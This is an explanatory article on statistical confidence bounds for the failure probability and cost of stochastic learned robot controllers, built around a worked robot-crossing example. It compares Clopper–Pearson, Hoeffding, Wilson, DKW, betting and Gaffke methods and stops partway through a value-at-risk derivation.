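# Statistical guarantees on the success probability and cost of stochastic learned robot controllers

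## What does a statistical guarantee on a robot controller say?

A statistical guarantee on a robot controller is an upper limit, calculated from a finite number of trial runs, on how often the controller fails or on the cost of its runs. The limit comes with a stated confidence because the trial runs are a random sample, and a lucky sample can make a bad controller look good. The tester needs only a record of how each run went, not access to the robot's software or knowledge of the controller's design.

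Engineers want such limits mainly for learned controllers. A controller, or policy, maps what the robot observes to its actions, and in a learned controller this mapping is usually a neural network. In *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) survey networks that turn laser scans, camera images or the tracked positions of pedestrians into velocity commands for service robots, warehouse robots and driverless cars. They call safety verification a critical challenge because the networks are hard to interpret and errors in perception can change their outputs. They also argue that a raw success or collision rate is not enough to show that a robot stays safe in rare or adversarial conditions. A confidence bound partly addresses this problem by accounting for the limited number of runs, but it does not cover conditions that the test leaves out.

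### Controllers, rollouts and scenarios

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) sets up the problem in a form that fits almost any robot. The robot starts in a random state X₀. At each step t it applies an action Uₜ, and the world moves to a new state Xₜ₊₁ whose distribution depends on Xₜ and Uₜ. The run ends after a fixed number of steps T, called the horizon, and one complete run is called a rollout. The tester only needs to be able to run the system repeatedly, in simulation or on the physical robot, and does not need a formula for its dynamics.

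Each rollout yields one number, the trajectory cost J. It is the sum of a cost for every step and a cost for the final state:

J = c₀(X₀, U₀) + … + c_{T−1}(X_{T−1}, U_{T−1}) + c_T(X_T)

In the simplest case, J is 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it succeeds. The probability that a fresh rollout fails is then q = Pr[J = 1].

The same controller produces different costs on different runs because several things vary randomly. *TASC* (Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) trains a wheeled service robot to cross a room full of simulated pedestrians, and its set-up includes most of these sources of randomness. The start position, heading and goal change from run to run. The simulator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m to the pedestrian positions that the robot observes. The pedestrians walk at different speeds, and each has a chance of about 6% per second of suddenly stopping for one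 to three seconds. The robot's own dynamics can also be random. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a test procedure for controllers that vendors deliver as closed software, imitates this by disturbing each action after the controller issues it and before the simulator carries it out.

A stochastic controller draws its action at random. The network of Malmir and colleagues outputs the centre of a bell curve over velocity commands, and during training the robot samples from that curve. During evaluation it always takes the centre, so the tested controller is deterministic, and a bound holds only for the version tested. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) uses "stochastic" in another sense. Its training method produces a probability distribution over whole controllers, and the guarantee concerns the average performance of controllers drawn from it.

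The scenario is everything random in a rollout that the controller does not choose: the start state, sensing errors, disturbances, layout, and obstacle motion. If people step aside for the robot, their motion depends partly on its actions, so the line between scenario and controller is less clear. The source of the randomness doesn't matter when counting failures. The same formulas applied in the simulated locomotion tests of Vincent and colleagues, where the dynamics were deterministic and only the start state varied.

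### A robot crossing a hall

The calculations use an invented example in which a robot has to cross a hall where people are walking. It fails if it collides or needs more than 60 s. The cost of a rollout is the crossing time, or 60 s if the robot fails. In 200 simulated crossings, the robot fails 4 times, the mean cost is 22 s, and the 30 fastest crossings each take 15 s.

Running out of time counts as a failure because, if only collisions counted, a robot that never left the entrance would have a perfect record. GS and colleagues count a run as failed if the robot misses the goal or breaks a safety limit, because a controller can avoid every safety violation by ending its runs at once. The cost needs a similar rule. Each failed run is recorded as 60 s, since a crash after five seconds would otherwise count as a very fast crossing. The four failures therefore contribute 240 s to the total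 of 4,400 s, and the 196 successful crossings average about 21.2 s.

A fixed horizon also means that every outcome is settled by the time the run ends. Without one, the tester sees only the beginning of a run that could go on forever. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, handle that case by adding the assumption that the score at any point never exceeds the score of the full run. This holds for "reaches the far door eventually" but not for "never collides", since a robot that gets through the first minute without a collision may still collide in the second.

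### Why a whole rollout is one data point

At ten decisions a second, the 200 crossings contain more than 40,000 time steps. These steps are not independent tests, because a pedestrian who blocks the robot at one step is almost certainly still there a tenth of a second later. Treating them as independent would make the bound far tighter than is justified.

The bounds require data that are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every data point comes from the same distribution and none affects another. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) notes that nearby time steps in robotics are correlated, so they fail this condition. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that data from a single trajectory may not immediately represent a stable distribution. Vincent and colleagues therefore treat each trajectory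 as one sample. Two trajectories can be independent if their start states and noise are drawn separately, even when the steps within each are strongly correlated.

Counting every rollout that finishes within a fixed time can bias the results. Simulators often start a new run as soon as the old one ends, so short runs take up too large a share of the count. This makes a controller that fails by crashing early look worse than it is, and one that fails by running out of time look better. Malmir and colleagues avoided this by running 10,000 copies of the room in parallel until just past their 20 s limit and counting only the first run in each.

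Treating the rollout as one number makes the statistics independent of the robot's complexity. Vincent and colleagues compare the simulator to an elaborate random number generator that outputs values of J. The chance of seeing k failures in n rollouts depends only on n and q. It doesn't depend on whether J came from a two-wheeled cart or from the simulated 20-degree-of-freedom hand that they also tested, or on how many parameters the controller's network has. By contrast, verification methods that divide the robot's state space into a grid typically need an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of state and input dimensions (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*).

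The same number of failures in 200 rollouts gives the same bound on failure probability for a complicated robot as for a simple one, although the complicated robot may well fail more often and each of its rollouts may take longer to simulate. But a single failure count doesn't show where in the state space the failures occur.

### Two probabilities in one statement

Four failures in 200 crossings is an observed rate of 2%. The true q could be 1% or 4%, since either value would produce four failures without extraordinary luck. A guarantee on q takes the form

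Pr[q ≤ bound] ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number the tester computes is at least as large as the true failure probability. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 4.5% on the hall robot's failure probability.

This statement contains two probabilities. The failure probability q is the chance that the next crossing fails, and it is a fixed but unknown property of the controller and the scenario distribution. The confidence level 1 − δ describes the reliability of the test. Another 200 crossings could have given a different failure count and therefore a different bound, and δ limits how often such a test produces a bound that is too low. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explicitly defines this confidence level as a probability over the draw of the evaluation sample. Such statements are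 called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Schnitzer and colleagues explain "probably" as the confidence level and "approximately" as the risk that remains even when the bound is right.

Vincent and colleagues checked the outer probability by experiment. Using 10,000 rollouts, they estimated the true failure probability of a simulated walking robot with a fixed sequence of actions. They then computed the bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 fresh rollouts with δ = 0.2. Some of the bounds fell below the true failure probability, but no more than the fifth that δ allows. In practice a tester has only one batch of rollouts and cannot tell from it whether the resulting bound is too low.

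δ and the failure probability are different quantities, but they are easy to confuse, especially when both are 5%. GS and colleagues separate them with a threshold, here called ε, for the failure probability the deployer will tolerate. The controller passes only if the bound is at most ε. With ε = 5%, the hall robot passes at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the same 200 crossings give a bound above 5%, so the robot no longer passes. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), however, uses δ for the failure probability itself.

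The guarantee also bounds only the average chance of a collision over all scenarios in the test distribution, weighted by how likely each one is. In a particular run, the chance may be far above 4.5% once someone steps in front of the robot halfway across, or close to zero if the hall is empty.

Those proportions can greatly affect the overall failure rate. Malmir and colleagues' robot failed in 6.6% of runs with five pedestrians and in 21.2% of runs with ten. In a building where each crowd size occurs half the time, the overall failure rate would be about 14%, which overstates the risk in quiet hours and understates it in busy ones. A value of q therefore means very little without a stated scenario distribution.

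A tester can get a stronger guarantee by sampling at two levels, first environments and then rollouts within each one. Schnitzer and colleagues treat each environment as a separate task with its own success probability, and bound the share of tasks in which the controller performs well enough. In their example, a walker must take five steps and slips with probability p at each one, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵. That is 95% on a floor with p = 0.01 and 59% on a floor with p = 0.1, a difference that an average over floors would hide. This approach requires more data, and they sampled 250 floors and ran 1,000 rollouts on each.

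### What the bounds assume

The basic bounds rest on four assumptions.

1. The rollouts are i.i.d. GS and colleagues secure this in simulation by drawing a new start state and new noise for every run and resetting the simulator completely, so that nothing carries over. On hardware it is harder. A draining battery, or people who get used to the robot, can link one run to the next.

2. The test distribution equals the deployment distribution. For a simulator, Vincent and colleagues require that it exactly reproduce the random dynamics that the robot meets in use. They concede that this never quite holds, which is why simulator error needs an analysis of its own.

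3. The controller is fixed before testing. Nobody may retrain it, tune it or select it on the strength of the same rollouts that go into the bound. Malmir and colleagues, for instance, picked which saved version of their network to evaluate by its success rate in training, and then measured that version on separate runs.

4. The horizon is fixed. The hall bound concerns one crossing of up to 60 s and cannot be read as a bound on a day's work. If q were 2% and the robot made 100 independent crossings a day, it would fail at least once on about 87% of days.

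Nothing in this list restricts the shape of the cost distribution. Crossing times may cluster around two values or have a long tail of near-timeouts, and the bound on q still holds, so statisticians call it distribution-free. A model-based proof, by contrast, needs known dynamics. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) starts from a given stochastic model of the dynamics and bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state separately for each small region of starting states.

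## How do counted successes and failures bound the success probability?

The hall robot's upper bound of about 4.5%, from 4 failures in 200 crossings, comes from the binomial distribution. If every rollout fails independently with probability q, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in n rollouts is

Bin(k; n, q) = C(n, 0) q⁰ (1 − q)ⁿ + C(n, 1) q¹ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n rollouts fail. The probability of at most k failures falls as the failure probability q rises.

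### The Clopper–Pearson bound

After seeing four failures, a tester can calculate how likely four or fewer failures would be for each possible value of q.

| Candidate failure probability | Chance of 4 or fewer failures in 200 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 63% |
| 3% | 28% |
| 4% | 9.5% |
| 4.52% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

With δ = 0.05, the tester rules out every candidate that gives the result a chance below 5%. The largest candidate left is 4.52%, and that is the upper bound. In general,

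upper bound = the largest q′ for which Bin(k; n, q′) ≥ δ

Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and Vincent and colleagues apply its one-sided form to robot rollouts. Statistical software computes the bound as the point below which a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k has probability 1 − δ. For the hall robot, the parameters are 5 and 196. With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − q′)ⁿ = δ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), or 1.5% after 200 crossings.

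An upper bound on the failure probability also gives a lower bound on the success probability, so with 95% confidence the hall robot succeeds at least 95.5% of the time. A two-sided interval splits δ between its two limits. For the hall robot's failure probability, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5.04%. Its upper limit is higher than the one-sided bound of 4.52% because only half of δ is available for that side. Only the upper limit matters for a safety claim, so the one-sided bound is the better choice.

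### Why the bound covers every true value

In the table, the failure count is known and q varies, but the guarantee is for a fixed q and a count that can vary. The proof by Vincent and colleagues connects the two.

1. Fix the true q. The bound is at least q exactly when Bin(k; n, q) ≥ δ, because Bin falls as q rises.
2. Let k* be the smallest failure count for which Bin(k*; n, q) ≥ δ. The bound is too low only when the test produces fewer than k* failures.
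3. The chance of fewer than k* failures is Bin(k* − 1; n, q). This is below δ, since otherwise k* − 1 would already have met the condition in step 2. If k* is 0, the bound can't be too low at all.

The argument works for any q, so the tester doesn't need to know the true value.

Suppose the hall robot's true failure rate is 5%. In 200 runs, it has a 2.6% chance of failing four times or fewer and a 6.2% chance of failing five times or fewer, so k* is 5. The bound falls below 5% only if the robot fails four times or fewer, which happens in 2.6% of tests.

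That is less than the 5% that δ allows. The bound is often more conservative than necessary, because failures come in whole numbers and the error rate can't be tuned to exactly δ. Vincent and colleagues mention methods by Eudey and by Stevens that achieve the chosen confidence exactly by adding a random draw to the calculation. Two testers with the same four failures could then report different bounds, which would be awkward in a safety certificate. No one-sided bound computed without a random draw improves on Clopper–Pearson.

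Vincent and colleagues contrast this kind of guarantee with three common practices in robotics: assuming a known distribution, such as a bell curve; using a large number of rollouts with no formal guarantee; and giving a guarantee that holds only as the number of rollouts approaches infinity. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any number of rollouts, although with only 10 it will be high. Under the same basic assumptions, it also applies when the simulator is a learned model.

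### Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound

Hoeffding's inequality is a popular alternative with a much simpler formula. For counted failures, it limits the chance that the observed rate k/n falls short of the true q by a margin t or more:

Pr[q − k/n ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). With 200 crossings, an observed failure rate of 2% and δ = 0.05, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so the upper bound on the failure probability is 10.7%. Clopper–Pearson gives a margin of only 2.5 points on the same data, for a bound of 4.5%. Reaching that bound with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 2,400 crossings at the same observed failure rate.

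Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because its margin doesn't depend on the number of failures. The margin has to be large enough for a robot that fails half the time, whose observed failure rate over 200 crossings has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. At q = 2% the standard deviation is only 1 percentage point, but the margin is the same. However, the inequality also applies to averages of any quantity with known limits, such as a crossing time between 0 and 60 s.

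Okamoto proved the version for proportions in 1959. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against using it to estimate probabilities. When they asked for 90% confidence with 50 samples, its intervals contained the true value more than 98% of the time. A tester who needs only 90% confidence therefore gets wider intervals than necessary or has to run more rollouts.

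### Why Wald and Wilson intervals can fall short

The standard textbook method, the Wald interval, replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. Its upper limit is

k/n + z √((k/n)(1 − k/n) / n)

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided limit at 95%. The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve but handles the spread better. Wald calculates the spread once, from the observed rate. Wilson checks each candidate q using the spread that this q would produce, and keeps the candidates that lie within z standard deviations of the observed rate.

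| Method | Upper bound for 4 failures in 200, at 95% | Guaranteed for every q? |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 3.6% | No |
| Wilson | 4.4% | No |
| Clopper–Pearson | 4.5% | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 10.7% | Yes |

The Wald bound is dangerous for good controllers. If the robot never fails in the test, k/n and the estimated spread are both zero, so the upper bound is 0%. If the true q is 1%, this will happen in about 13% of tests with 200 crossings, so the bound will be too low more often than the stated error rate of 5%.

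The Wilson bound's shortfall is smaller. Suppose the hall robot's true failure probability is 4.4%. A test with four failures gives a Wilson bound of 4.38%, just below the true value, and a test with fewer failures gives a lower bound. Four or fewer failures occur in 5.8% of tests, slightly more than the 5% that δ allows.

Budde and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference between average and worst-case coverage. Coverage is the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true value. Many popular methods reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of q between 0 and 1. But a particular controller has just one q, which is close to zero if the controller is good. Higher coverage for controllers that fail half the time does not make the interval for this one more reliable. Budde and colleagues therefore call a method sound only if its coverage reaches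 the stated level at every q.

They checked several methods at 50 samples and 90% confidence. Only 51 counts are possible, so they could calculate the coverage exactly for each q by adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose interval contains q. The coverage of the Wald, plain Wilson and Student's t intervals fell below 90% for some values of q. Clopper–Pearson stayed at or above 90% for every q. So did a Wilson interval with a continuity correction, a small adjustment for the fact that counts are whole numbers, and it was almost the same width as Clopper–Pearson. But earlier work that they cite found that the corrected Wilson interval's coverage is too low at high confidence levels when q is near 0 or 1, as it is in most safety tests.

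Unsound methods are common even in specialist software such as statistical model checkers, which simulate a model of a random system many times to estimate how likely it is to meet a requirement. Budde and colleagues examined the default methods of current tools. Of the eight tools that could estimate a probability from a fixed number of simulations, five used a sound method, though three of those five used Okamoto's bound, which requires more simulations than necessary. The other three used an unsound method: a normal, Student's t or uncorrected Wilson interval. Of the ten tools that could decide during the test when to stop, only two had a sound default. Even Clopper–Pearson loses its guarantee if the tester recalculates the interval after every rollout and stops once it is narrow enough.

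The authors also develop MODES, one of these tools, and have since made Clopper–Pearson its default for probabilities. They list two other sound methods, one by Blyth, Still and Casella and one by Wang, that produce shorter two-sided intervals but are hard to program and slow to compute.

### The case for Wilson intervals

Wilson intervals are still a reasonable way to show the uncertainty in an experiment. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, uses them to work out how many trials researchers should run. Abuelsamen notes that Wilson limits always lie between 0 and 1, and that the interval keeps a sensible width when a robot succeeds every time or never. The Wald interval can extend below 0 or above 1, and it has zero width when every trial has the same outcome.

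The intervals are also short. For 5 successes in 10 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 19% to 81%. Good average coverage may be enough when the aim is to describe typical uncertainty across many experiments.

In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models design the training set-up for a robot controller, and ran the whole process ten times for each task. On a simulated walking task, nine of the ten runs produced a controller that met the success criteria, giving a 95% Wilson interval of 60% to 98%. The coding agent Codex succeeded in four of ten runs, giving an interval of 17% to 69%. The two intervals overlap despite the difference of five successes. They estimate the probability that a new design-and-training run produces a good controller, which is different from the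 probability that a finished controller succeeds on its next rollout.

With ten trials, actual coverage can also differ greatly from stated coverage. If the true success probability is 98.3%, a 95% Wilson interval from ten trials contains it only 84% of the time. Ten successes give an interval that includes 98.3%, but a single failure lowers the upper end to 98.2%. This error makes the robot look worse than it is, so it wouldn't lead anyone to approve an unsafe controller, but it does mean that the interval's 95% coverage isn't guaranteed.

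Omitting the interval altogether is probably a bigger problem in practice than the choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson. Abuelsamen found that 89 of the 113 papers report experiments on real robots, and 19 of those do not report the number of trials. An interval cannot be computed from a percentage without that number. Among papers that report the number of trials for each condition, the most common number is ten.

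The choice is easier for a safety certificate, because Clopper–Pearson's stated confidence holds for every q and the method raises the hall robot's bound only from 4.4% to 4.5%.

### Turning the bound into an acceptance test

A deployer who needs a yes-or-no answer can fix ε before the test and accept the controller if the upper bound on its failure probability is at most ε. Vincent and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a controller that fails more often than ε is at most δ. Such a controller is accepted only if the bound falls below its true failure probability q, and the Clopper–Pearson guarantee limits the chance of that to δ.

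This is stricter than setting a pass mark for the observed success rate. Je-Gal and colleagues, for instance, count a trained controller as successful if it completes at least 16 of 20 episodes. That criterion works for comparing systems but would be weak as a safety certificate, because four failures in 20 episodes give a 95% upper bound of 40% on the failure probability.

Vincent and colleagues tried their test on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A rollout succeeded if the height of the robot's torso stayed between 0.5 and 1 throughout. They required a success probability of at least 0.7, so ε was 0.3, and set δ to 0.2. Each test used ten rollouts. The robot passes with at most one failure, because one failure gives an upper bound of 27% on the failure probability, while two give 38%, which exceeds the 30% allowed.

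The experiment used 20 fixed sequences of random actions as controllers, to get both good and bad ones and see whether the test could tell them apart. For each controller, 1,000 rollouts provided an estimate of the true success probability, and the ten-rollout test was then repeated 1,000 times with fresh data. The share of tests that each controller passed closely matched the binomial prediction. No controller with a success probability below the required 0.7 passed more than 20% of the time.

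The same prediction shows how the test improves with more rollouts. Vincent and colleagues plot the chance of acceptance against the true success probability for 10, 50, 100 and 500 rollouts. The curve gets steeper as n grows and approaches a step at 0.7, where the test would accept every good controller and reject every bad one. The binomial formula gives these values:

| Rollouts | Failures allowed | Bad controller accepted (success just below 70%) | Good controller rejected (success 75%) | Good controller rejected (success 80%) | Good controller rejected (success 90%) |
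|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15% | 76% | 62% | 26% |
| 50 | 11 | 14% | 62% | 29% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 25 | 16% | 45% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 500 | 140 | 18% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The third column stays below 20% at every sample size, as δ requires. The main benefit of more rollouts is that good controllers fail the test less often. With ten rollouts, a controller that succeeds 80% of the time fails the test more often than it passes, even though it comfortably meets the requirement. With 100 rollouts, it fails the test only 9% of the time.

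The same difficulty arises with the hall robot. With ε = 5% and δ = 5%, it passes the test if it fails at most four times in 200 crossings. A robot with a true failure probability of 2% is well below the 5% limit, but it would still be rejected 37% of the time. An engineer who wants a good robot to pass reliably has to plan for more rollouts than the minimum needed to pass at all.

δ is also easy to misread here. It limits the chance that a given bad controller passes, but it is not the share of accepted controllers that are bad. If a company submits 100 controllers that each fail 31% of the time, the ten-rollout Ant test will accept about 13 of them, and all 13 will be below standard. The share of bad controllers among those accepted depends on how many bad ones were submitted, which the test can't measure.

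Rejection doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe either, because the test may have been too short. Budde and colleagues describe a version of the test with three answers, based on a two-sided interval. The answer is yes if the whole interval lies at or below ε, no if it lies at or above ε, and unknown if ε falls inside it. Twenty failures in 200 crossings would give an interval from about 6% to 15%, so the answer at ε = 5% would be no. The hall robot's four failures give an interval that ends at 5.04%, so the answer is unknown, although the same data pass the one-sided test.

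## How can expected cost and other cost measures be bounded?

A failure count doesn't distinguish a 59 s crossing from a 15 s one, but the trajectory cost J does. The hall robot's mean cost over 200 crossings was 22 s, but its expected cost E[J], the average over all the crossings it could make, may be higher. Like the bound on q, an upper bound on E[J] holds with probability at least 1 − δ. But a cost can take many values, so the tester can't find this bound by counting failures and using the binomial distribution.

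### Why an average needs a known maximum

Without prior knowledge of the largest possible costs, no finite number of rollouts can bound E[J] from above. Suppose the hall robot had no time limit and got stuck for a million seconds in one crossing out of 10,000. This would add 100 s to its expected cost. A test of 200 crossings would miss the event 98% of the time, and the results would then look just like those of a robot that never gets stuck. Whatever upper bound the tester reported, a long enough delay would push the true mean above it. Vincent and colleagues use this kind of example to explain why every such bound needs some knowledge of the tail, meaning the rare high costs.

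Confidence intervals based on a normal distribution can fail badly when the mean depends on rare, large values. Budde and colleagues tested the standard 95% interval on a model that gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and nothing otherwise, so the true mean is 1. With 500 simulations, the interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. In the other tests, the large reward never occurred, so the interval contained only zero.

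The simplest remedy is to use a cost with a known maximum, J_ub. The hall robot's cost, for example, can't exceed 60 s per crossing. If the cost is a sum over time steps, the tester can get J_ub by multiplying the largest possible cost of one step by the number of steps. J_ub doesn't have to be the exact maximum, but a needlessly high value loosens the bound.

If the cost has no natural maximum, the tester can clip it by recording every cost above a chosen cap as the cap itself. The bound then applies to the mean of the clipped cost, which may be lower than E[J]. For example, if the owner of a delivery robot clips its repair bills at $10,000 and obtains an upper bound of $50 per run, crashes that cost $500,000 could still make the true average much higher. The hall's 60 s rule has a similar effect, since a collision that injures someone counts for no more than a timeout. A bound on the mean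 crossing time should therefore come with a separate bound on q.

A tester can also assume that the cost is sub-Gaussian, meaning that high costs become rare at least as quickly as under a bell curve of known width. This is a weaker assumption than a maximum cost, because every bounded cost is sub-Gaussian. But the tester has to supply the width, and 200 rollouts can't confirm it, because they would probably miss a costly delay that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts.

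### The DKW bound on expected cost

Once there is a maximum, the tester can bound the mean by first bounding the whole distribution of costs. Let F(y) be the true probability that a rollout costs at most y, and let F̂(y) be the share of test rollouts that did. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how much better the sample can look than the truth:

Pr[F̂(y) − F(y) ≤ η for every y] ≥ 1 − δ, where η = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

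This one-sided form holds for any distribution and any δ up to 0.5. For 200 crossings and δ = 0.05, the DKW gap η is about 0.087. So if 90% of the test crossings took at most 30 s, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 81.3% of all crossings do. The corresponding bounds for all other time limits hold simultaneously, with the same 95% confidence.

The bound on the mean follows in three steps.

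1. Lower the sampled curve F̂ by η at every cost below the maximum. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lowered curve lies on or below the true one, so it describes costs at least as bad as the real ones.
2. Lowering the curve removes a share η of the probability from the cheapest rollouts. Since the total must stay at 1, put this share at the maximum cost J_ub, which is the worst place it could go.
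3. Compute the mean of the resulting distribution.

To write this as a formula, sort the costs from lowest to highest and let J₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th in the list. Let k be the smallest index for which k/n ≥ η. Then

upper bound on E[J] = η J_ub + (k/n − η) J₍ₖ₎ + (J₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + J₍ₙ₎)/n

For the hall robot, η corresponds to about 17.3 of the 200 crossings. The 30 fastest crossings each took 15 s, so the tester moves 17.3 crossings from 15 s to 60 s. This raises the mean by 0.0865 × 45 ≈ 3.9 s, giving an upper bound of 25.9 s. T. W. Anderson published an equivalent bound in 1969.

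Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 27.2 s on the same data, because it adds η times the full range of 60 s, as if the 17.3 fastest crossings had taken no time. If the tester knew beforehand that no crossing can take less than 15 s, it would also give 25.9 s.

Budde and colleagues prove that, for a two-sided interval, the DKW limits always lie within Hoeffding's and can be up to twice as close together. On 44 benchmark problems with 500,000 simulations each, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW intervals. But the maximum rewards they calculated were far above typical rewards, so most of the improvement was at the lower end and the upper limits were similar. A cost certificate uses only the upper limit, so DKW improves it by much less than a factor of 1.72.

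Both methods are very sensitive to the maximum. If the hall's time limit were 600 s and the recorded costs stayed the same, the DKW bound would rise by 0.0865 × 540 ≈ 47 s. Both are also more conservative than necessary. Budde and colleagues repeated a 1,000-simulation test 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmarks at 95% confidence. The DKW interval contained the true mean at least 99.9% of the time on every benchmark, while the bell-curve interval contained it significantly less than 95% of the time on 10 of them.

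### Tighter bounds from betting

Most of the hall robot's crossing times are close together, and a method that uses this can give a tighter bound on the mean. Suppose 30 crossings took 15 s, 150 took about 20.9 s, 16 took 36 s, and the 4 failures count as 60 s each. The mean is still 22 s.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, turn the problem into a game. Divide each cost by the maximum, so that it becomes a number X between 0 and 1, and pick a candidate value m for the mean. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before every rollout that its cost will be below m. Each rollout multiplies the gambler's money by

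1 + λ(m − X)

where λ is the stake. The gambler may change λ from one rollout to the next, but has to choose it before seeing the result.

If the true mean is m or higher, no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with one unit then has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ units. So if the gambler reaches 20 units, the tester can rule out m at 95% confidence. The upper bound is the smallest value above which the tester can rule out every candidate m.

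For the candidate m = 24 s (0.4 on the scaled range), the gambler uses a constant stake of λ = 0.9, chosen in advance. A 15 s crossing multiplies the money by 1.135 and a 20.9 s crossing by 1.047. A 36 s crossing cuts it to 82%, and a failure cuts it to 46%. After all 200 crossings the gambler has more than 75 units, which rules out 24 s as too high. For a candidate of 23 s the gambler ends with only about 4 units, too few to rule it out. The final amount reaches 20 units for a candidate just under 23.6 s, so that is the upper bound.

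The 1/δ limit applies throughout the game, so the tester can check the bound after every rollout and stop as soon as it is low enough. Stopping this way would invalidate a Clopper–Pearson bound. The rollouts don't have to be independent, as long as the expected cost of the next one stays the same whatever happened before.

Several newer methods are designed for tests whose length is fixed in advance. *STaR-Bets* (2025) presents a betting method for small samples and notes that no optimal interval is known when the shape of the distribution is unknown. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) sets each stake according to the gambler's current money and the number of rollouts left. For large independent samples, the width of its interval approaches that of the normal-approximation interval, and the guarantee still holds for every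 sample size. Earlier betting intervals stayed wider no matter how much data they used.

Norbert Gaffke proposed a different method in 2005, and Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that it is valid. For an upper bound, the tester adds one imaginary rollout at the maximum cost and averages all n + 1 costs with random weights. The tester repeats this many times with new random weights, and the bound is the value that a fraction 1 − δ of the averages do not exceed. If every cost is 0 or 1, this is exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that Gaffke's test is never weaker than betting with the best constant stake, even when the gambler picks that stake in hindsight.

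| Method | Upper bound on the hall robot's mean cost, at 95% | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 22.9 s | No |
| Gaffke | about 23.2 s | Yes |
| Betting, constant stake of 0.9 | 23.6 s | Yes |
| DKW | 25.9 s | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 27.2 s | Yes |

Gaffke's interval was the shortest in every simulation by Ming and colleagues. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas found that their own interval was about as short in their experiments, and shorter than Gaffke's when they added a random draw to the calculation. Gaffke's method requires independent rollouts. A simulator that resets completely meets this requirement, so the method is probably the best choice there. On hardware, one run may affect the next, and a betting bound requires a weaker assumption than independence.

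### Time to the goal without a time limit

All of these methods need the cost to have a maximum, and the time a robot takes to reach its goal may not have one. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of getting through a doorway on each attempt, and each attempt costs 1. It needs two attempts on average but could need any number, so its total cost has no maximum. Budde and colleagues point out that the same is true of every model where a run can repeat a costly loop any number of times.

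A sound two-sided bound is still provably possible if the robot moves at random among a finite number of states. The tester needs limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest cost of a state. From these, the tester can calculate how long a run must be before extending it hardly affects the mean. This length is too large to use in practice. For a model with only five states and a smallest transition probability of 5%, it is more than 100 million blocks of five steps.

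Their practical alternative, which sets a small share of the highest values to zero and averages the rest, gives only a lower bound on the mean. On the benchmarks, the gap between this bound and the true mean shrank by a factor of 2.6 for every tenfold increase in simulations. A lower bound is useful for a reward, where more is better, but it doesn't limit how high a cost can be. For example, a robot that needs at least 20 s on average may average an hour. A tester who wants an upper bound on cost has to impose a time limit or choose a measure that ignores the most extreme runs.

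### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR), a measure borrowed from finance, ignores those runs. It is the cost level that a chosen fraction τ of rollouts does not exceed:

VaR_τ(J) = the smallest y for which Pr[J ≤ y] ≥ τ

If the hall robot's VaR at τ = 0.9 is 30 s, at least 90% of its crossings take 30 s or less. The rest can be arbitrarily long without changing the VaR, so a bound on VaR doesn't require a maximum crossing time.

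Vincent and colleagues derive a bound that equals one of the observed costs, so the tester only has to work out which one.

1. The k-th lowest cost J₍ₖ₎ is too low as a bound only if at least k rollouts cost less than the true VaR.
2. By the definition of VaR, each rollout has a probability of at most τ of costing less than it.
3. The number of such rollouts therefore behaves at worst like a binomial count with n trials and probability τ. Choose the smallest k for which the chance of k or more is at most δ.

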